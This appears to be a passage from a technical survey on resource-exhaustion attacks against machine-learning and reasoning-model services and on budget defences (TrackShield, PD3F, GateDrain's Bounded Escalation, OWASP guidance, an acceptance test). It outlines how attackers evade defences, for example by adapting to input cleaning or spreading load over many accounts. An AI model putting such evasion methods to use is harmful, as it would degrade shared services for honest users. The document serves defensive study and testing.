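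On ordinary video, the defence lowered a standard tracking score slightly, from 57.6 to 56.5. With a more sensitive alarm, the score fell to 17.4 because the alarm was on for nearly every ordinary frame. The researchers set the caps using clean frames from the same video they later attacked. A car on a new street would have no such frames, so caps for real use would need to be looser or be based on a much wider range of scenes.

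A cap on one stage does not limit the work done in earlier stages. A second tracker, BoT-SORT-ReID, computes a description of each object's appearance, a step called re-identification, before it matches boxes to tracks. The attack raised its tracking time from 0.11 to 26.65 seconds per frame. TrackShield cut this to 10.94 seconds, which is still about 100 times the normal time. Re-identification took about 10.85 of those seconds because it processed every false box before the caps applied. A limit on the number of boxes passed from the detector to the tracker would also cap the work of re-identification.

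All the attacked frames came from an attack on the undefended system. An attacker who knows about TrackShield cannot exceed the 564 pairs, but could target the steps outside the caps or try to avoid triggering the alarm. Gu and colleagues tested neither strategy, so the guarantee covers the matching work, and the measured latencies apply only to this attack.

### Four kinds of control on reasoning length

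Many methods make reasoning models write less, mostly to save money. The survey by Gu and colleagues ranks them by what they guarantee.

| Control | Example | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | The server stops the output at a set number of tokens | A maximum for every request |
| Statistical stopping | Conformal Thinking | A limited risk of error, under stated assumptions |
| Trained brevity | CoT-Valve | None; shorter reasoning in tests |
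| A request to be brief | TALE, Concise CoT | None; the model may ignore it |

Conformal Thinking stops a model's reasoning once the model seems confident enough or more reasoning seems unlikely to help. Statistical guarantees of this type usually assume that new requests resemble the ones used to set the stopping rule, and an attacker has good reason to send requests that don't.

CoT-Valve adjusts a model's weights so that a developer can lengthen or shorten its reasoning. On school mathematics questions, it shortened the reasoning from 741 tokens to 225 and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. TALE estimates how difficult a question is and writes a token budget into the prompt. Concise CoT adds an instruction to be concise, which shortened answers by roughly 48% and barely affected accuracy outside mathematics. A hostile customer who controls the prompt can remove or contradict either instruction.

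Training a model to give shorter answers can increase the amplification factor if the output limit stays the same. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a model that normally writes 741 tokens has a maximum factor of about 11. If training cuts its normal output to 225, the maximum rises to about 36. The attacker can't force more work than before, but a server sized for the shorter answers has less capacity to absorb it. Shorter answers help against the attack when the operator uses them to lower the enforced limit too.

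### PD3F: limits that depend on reputation

A service can also give each customer a different budget. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each finished request by how far its running time, processor use, memory use and length differ from those of ordinary requests. Suspicious requests lower a customer's reputation, and the server serves customers with a high reputation first.

Reputation also sets the length of the answer. A customer with a full score gets the system's maximum, and one with a score of zero gets twice the average length. With an average of 300 tokens and a maximum of 8,000, a customer with half the full score would get:

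600 + 0.5 × (8,000 − 600) = 4,300 tokens

At that point the server makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, so the model tends to finish soon, rather than cutting the answer off. The survey lists PD3F under enforcement, but this type of limit is soft, and an operator who needs a firm maximum still has to set one.

Zhang and colleagues tested six open models in a simulation. Most runs had 10 users who each sent five requests. Under the long-prompt attack AutoDoS, the server with scoring completed nearly 500% more ordinary requests per minute than one that handled requests in order of arrival, and about 200% more than one that gave each user a turn. Some of the benefit therefore comes from taking turns, which needs no scoring.

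Without an attack, four models completed 10 to 24% more requests per minute than when requests were served in order of arrival, one completed 5% fewer, and the 70-billion-weight Llama model completed 40% fewer. An operator of that last model would lose this throughput every day in exchange for protection against an occasional attack.

Unlike a plain budget, PD3F also has to judge which requests are attacks. It identified the three attacks in the study almost perfectly, but these were existing attacks that nobody had adapted to keep a good reputation score. New customers start with a full score, so someone who opens a new account for each request would get the longest limit every time, unless opening an account costs something.

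### GateDrain: when a device decides what the cloud must do

Some systems run a small model on a device and send an input to a larger model in the cloud only when the small model's confidence is low. An attacker who can lower that confidence can create work for a server that many people share. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied this attack and a budget to defend against it.

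The small model classified a picture in 1.3 milliseconds. If its two best guesses were too close in probability, the picture went to the cloud model, which took 27.4 milliseconds. Small changes to the pixels raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud model from 46.3% to 99.9%, an amplification factor of 2.16.

Attackers with less access also raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud. Pictures prepared on a different model raised it to 69.4%. An attacker who saw only whether each picture went to the cloud raised it to 88.5%, with at most 31 tries per picture. Applying one fixed pattern to every picture raised it to 78.8%. An attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't need to change them, because almost half of ordinary pictures already go to the cloud and the attacker can send only those.

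A factor of about two can do a lot of harm to a busy server. The cloud model could process 36.5 pictures per second. With 50 requests per second from all devices together, the load on the cloud was:

- without an attack: 50 × 0.46 = 23 per second, or 63% of capacity
- with half the requests hostile: 25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 per second, or 100% of capacity

Ordinary users' p99 latency in the cloud rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.5, although nobody sent more requests. At 30 requests per second instead of 50, it rose by a factor of only 1.6. Spare capacity is therefore also a defence, at least against an attack with a factor this low.

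### Why cleaning the pictures failed

Gu and colleagues first tried to remove the changes before the input reached the small model. They tested twelve settings: JPEG compression at three quality levels, three reductions in the number of colours, random noise at three levels, a smoothing filter, random resizing, and colour reduction combined with smoothing.

The strongest JPEG setting lowered the share of pictures sent to the cloud under the original attack from 99.9% to 85.6%. When the researchers adapted the attack to account for the cleaning step, the share returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve. On ordinary pictures, cleaning lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, so the defence added to the load.

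DefQ, the JPEG-based defence for early-exit networks, was not one of the twelve, so this result casts doubt on it without settling the matter.

### A budget for each customer and a budget for everyone

The second defence, Bounded Escalation, leaves the pictures alone and limits how many reach the cloud. Each sender has an allowance of credits and spends one on every cloud request. It holds at most 5 credits and gains 0.69 per second, so over a period of *t* seconds:

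cloud requests from one sender ≤ 5 + 0.69 × *t*

That is about 46 requests in a minute. But an attacker who opens 250 accounts gets 250 allowances, or 11,600 requests a minute, while the server can process only about 2,190. The designers therefore added a single allowance shared by everyone who has not signed in. It holds at most 20 credits, refills at 14.95 credits per second, and admits no more than 917 requests a minute in total, regardless of the number of accounts. Signed-in customers also go first in the queue, and half of its 64 places are reserved for them. A device whose request is refused uses its own first answer.

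The next table shows simulated results for an attack spread over 250 accounts. Latency covers only the ordinary requests that the cloud accepted.

| Defence | p99 latency, signed-in users | p99 latency, all ordinary users | Ordinary requests refused, not signed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Individual allowances | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for signed-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
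| Allowances, priority and reserved places | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All of these and the shared allowance | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Individual allowances had almost no effect, because each of the 250 accounts stayed below its limit. Giving priority to signed-in users protected them by moving the whole delay onto users who had not signed in. Only the shared allowance shortened the wait for both groups, but it blocked more than half of the legitimate cloud requests from users who had not signed in.

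That figure follows from the request rates. Hostile accounts sent about 25 cloud requests per second and honest users without an account sent about 6, but their shared allowance admitted only 14.95 per second, or 48% of the total. The allowance applied equally to both groups, so about 52% of each group's requests were refused. A budget can limit attackers without identifying them, but it then also limits the honest users who share their allowance.

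A refused user still gets an answer, but a less reliable one. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all ordinary requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. They calculated this figure on the assumption that the attack does not affect how well the models handle ordinary pictures.

Most of the reduction in latency came from the simplest part of the policy, the shared allowance. In a shorter simulation, the shared allowance alone gave a p99 latency of 94 milliseconds across all ordinary users, compared with 87 for the full policy, and refused the same share. The extra rules matter when the operator wants to refuse fewer people. At 32 credits per second, refusals fell to between 1 and 3%, but overall latency returned to about 1.6 seconds. Signed-in users still had a p99 latency of 76 milliseconds under the full policy, compared with 1,623 under the shared allowance alone.

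The simulation used measured processing times, but it modeled a single server that handled one picture at a time, and it left out network delays. It also assumed that no attacker had a signed-in account. If some trusted customers' accounts were stolen, the service would need a shared limit for trusted customers too.

### Limits on bought-in models, and official advice

An application that buys its model from a provider can't put a cap inside the provider's server, so it depends on the settings the provider offers. These settings differ between services and change often. Four kinds of limit matter, and each has a detail to check in the provider's current documentation.

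| Limit | What it controls | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Tokens written in one reply | Whether hidden reasoning counts towards it |
| Reasoning | Tokens spent before the answer | Whether it is an enforced maximum or only a target |
| Rate | Use per minute | Whether it counts tokens or only requests |
| Spending | Money per day or month | Whether the service stops at the limit or only sends a warning |

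The rate limit also limits how large a bill can build up before anyone reacts. Suppose an account may use 200,000 output tokens per minute at $10 per million. It can spend $2 a minute, or $120 an hour. If the spending figures arrive six hours late, a daily limit of $100 can turn into a bill of more than $800. The application can avoid that delay by counting the tokens itself and refusing new requests once the count reaches the daily limit.

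OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance for developers, calls this problem "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts for demanding operations, and caps on queued and total actions. It also recommends designing the system to stay partly working under heavy load. The cap on total actions is especially useful for agents, because every call they make uses more compute.

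But the 2025 advice defines rate limiting by the number of requests, which misses a few requests that each take a lot of computation, and it doesn't mention limiting output or reasoning length. The 2026 edition moved the risk from tenth place to sixth. According to the security company Invicti, the entry now centres on the unequal costs to attacker and victim and on the resources that reasoning models use. This focus is much closer to the attacks in published research.

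Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST urges developers to test new defences against attackers who try to get around them, and sees a lack of reliable benchmarks. This advice concerns attacks that cause wrong answers or corrupt training data, but the twelve cleaning methods show that it applies to slowdowns as well.

### How budgets go wrong

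A budget can waste compute if a reasoning model reaches its limit before it gives an answer. Many users will then try again, and three attempts that each reach a 1,500-token limit use 4,500 tokens without producing an answer. Retries of the same question should therefore count towards one budget, and the service should tell users when it has stopped early so that they can ask for less.

Gu and colleagues recommend adapting the budget to the difficulty of each question, because a single fixed limit cuts off the hard ones. But an attack like ReasoningBomb uses puzzles that look as though they need long reasoning, and a budget based on apparent difficulty would give those puzzles the most tokens. An adaptive budget therefore still needs a fixed maximum.

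Per-customer limits can be unfair to heavy users. A company whose 200 employees share one account looks like one customer with 200 times the usual traffic. A limit based on the typical customer would block the company, while an attacker with 200 small accounts would stay under the limit on each. Operators can let known customers buy or request higher limits, as long as the system has enough capacity for everything promised.

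Separate limits may also fail to add up to a useful limit on the whole. An agent shows how quickly they multiply. If a reply may have 1,500 tokens, a task 20 calls, and a customer five tasks at once, then:

1,500 × 20 × 5 = 150,000 output tokens per customer at a time

An agent can do too much work over many calls even if each reply stays within its limit, and rereading its history at each call adds more. One remedy is a budget for the whole task that each call draws from. If an agent has 10,000 tokens left after six calls, its remaining calls can use at most 10,000 in total. Chains of different models need a common unit, such as processor time, because one run of a number-plate reader and one run of a small classifier take very different amounts of work.

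### A short acceptance test

A team can test most of a compute budget without building an attack. Before testing, it should write down the longest acceptable response time and the largest share of legitimate requests it is willing to cut off.

1. Find the line of code or the setting that enforces each cap, and confirm that it acts before the expensive work. If it acts afterwards, find out which later stage it protects.
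2. Replay ordinary traffic, including the busiest hours. Count the requests that each cap refuses or cuts short, separately for each group of customers and each kind of task.
3. Fill each stage exactly to its cap with artificial data, such as the maximum number of boxes or an answer of the maximum length. The whole system, with every earlier and later stage included, must still meet its deadline.
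4. Use up several customers' full allowances at the same time, and measure the p99 latency of everyone else. Repeat this with the same load spread over many new accounts.
5. Go over each cap on purpose and watch what the user or the vehicle receives. A refusal should arrive promptly, and the fallback should start without help.
6. Ask someone who knows the design to get around it, for example with retries, extra tool calls or work that happens before the first cap.

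The budget fails the test if any step exceeds the figures the team wrote down. The team needs to repeat the test whenever the model, hardware or default settings change, since each change can alter both how much compute ordinary inputs use and how long a full budget takes to run.
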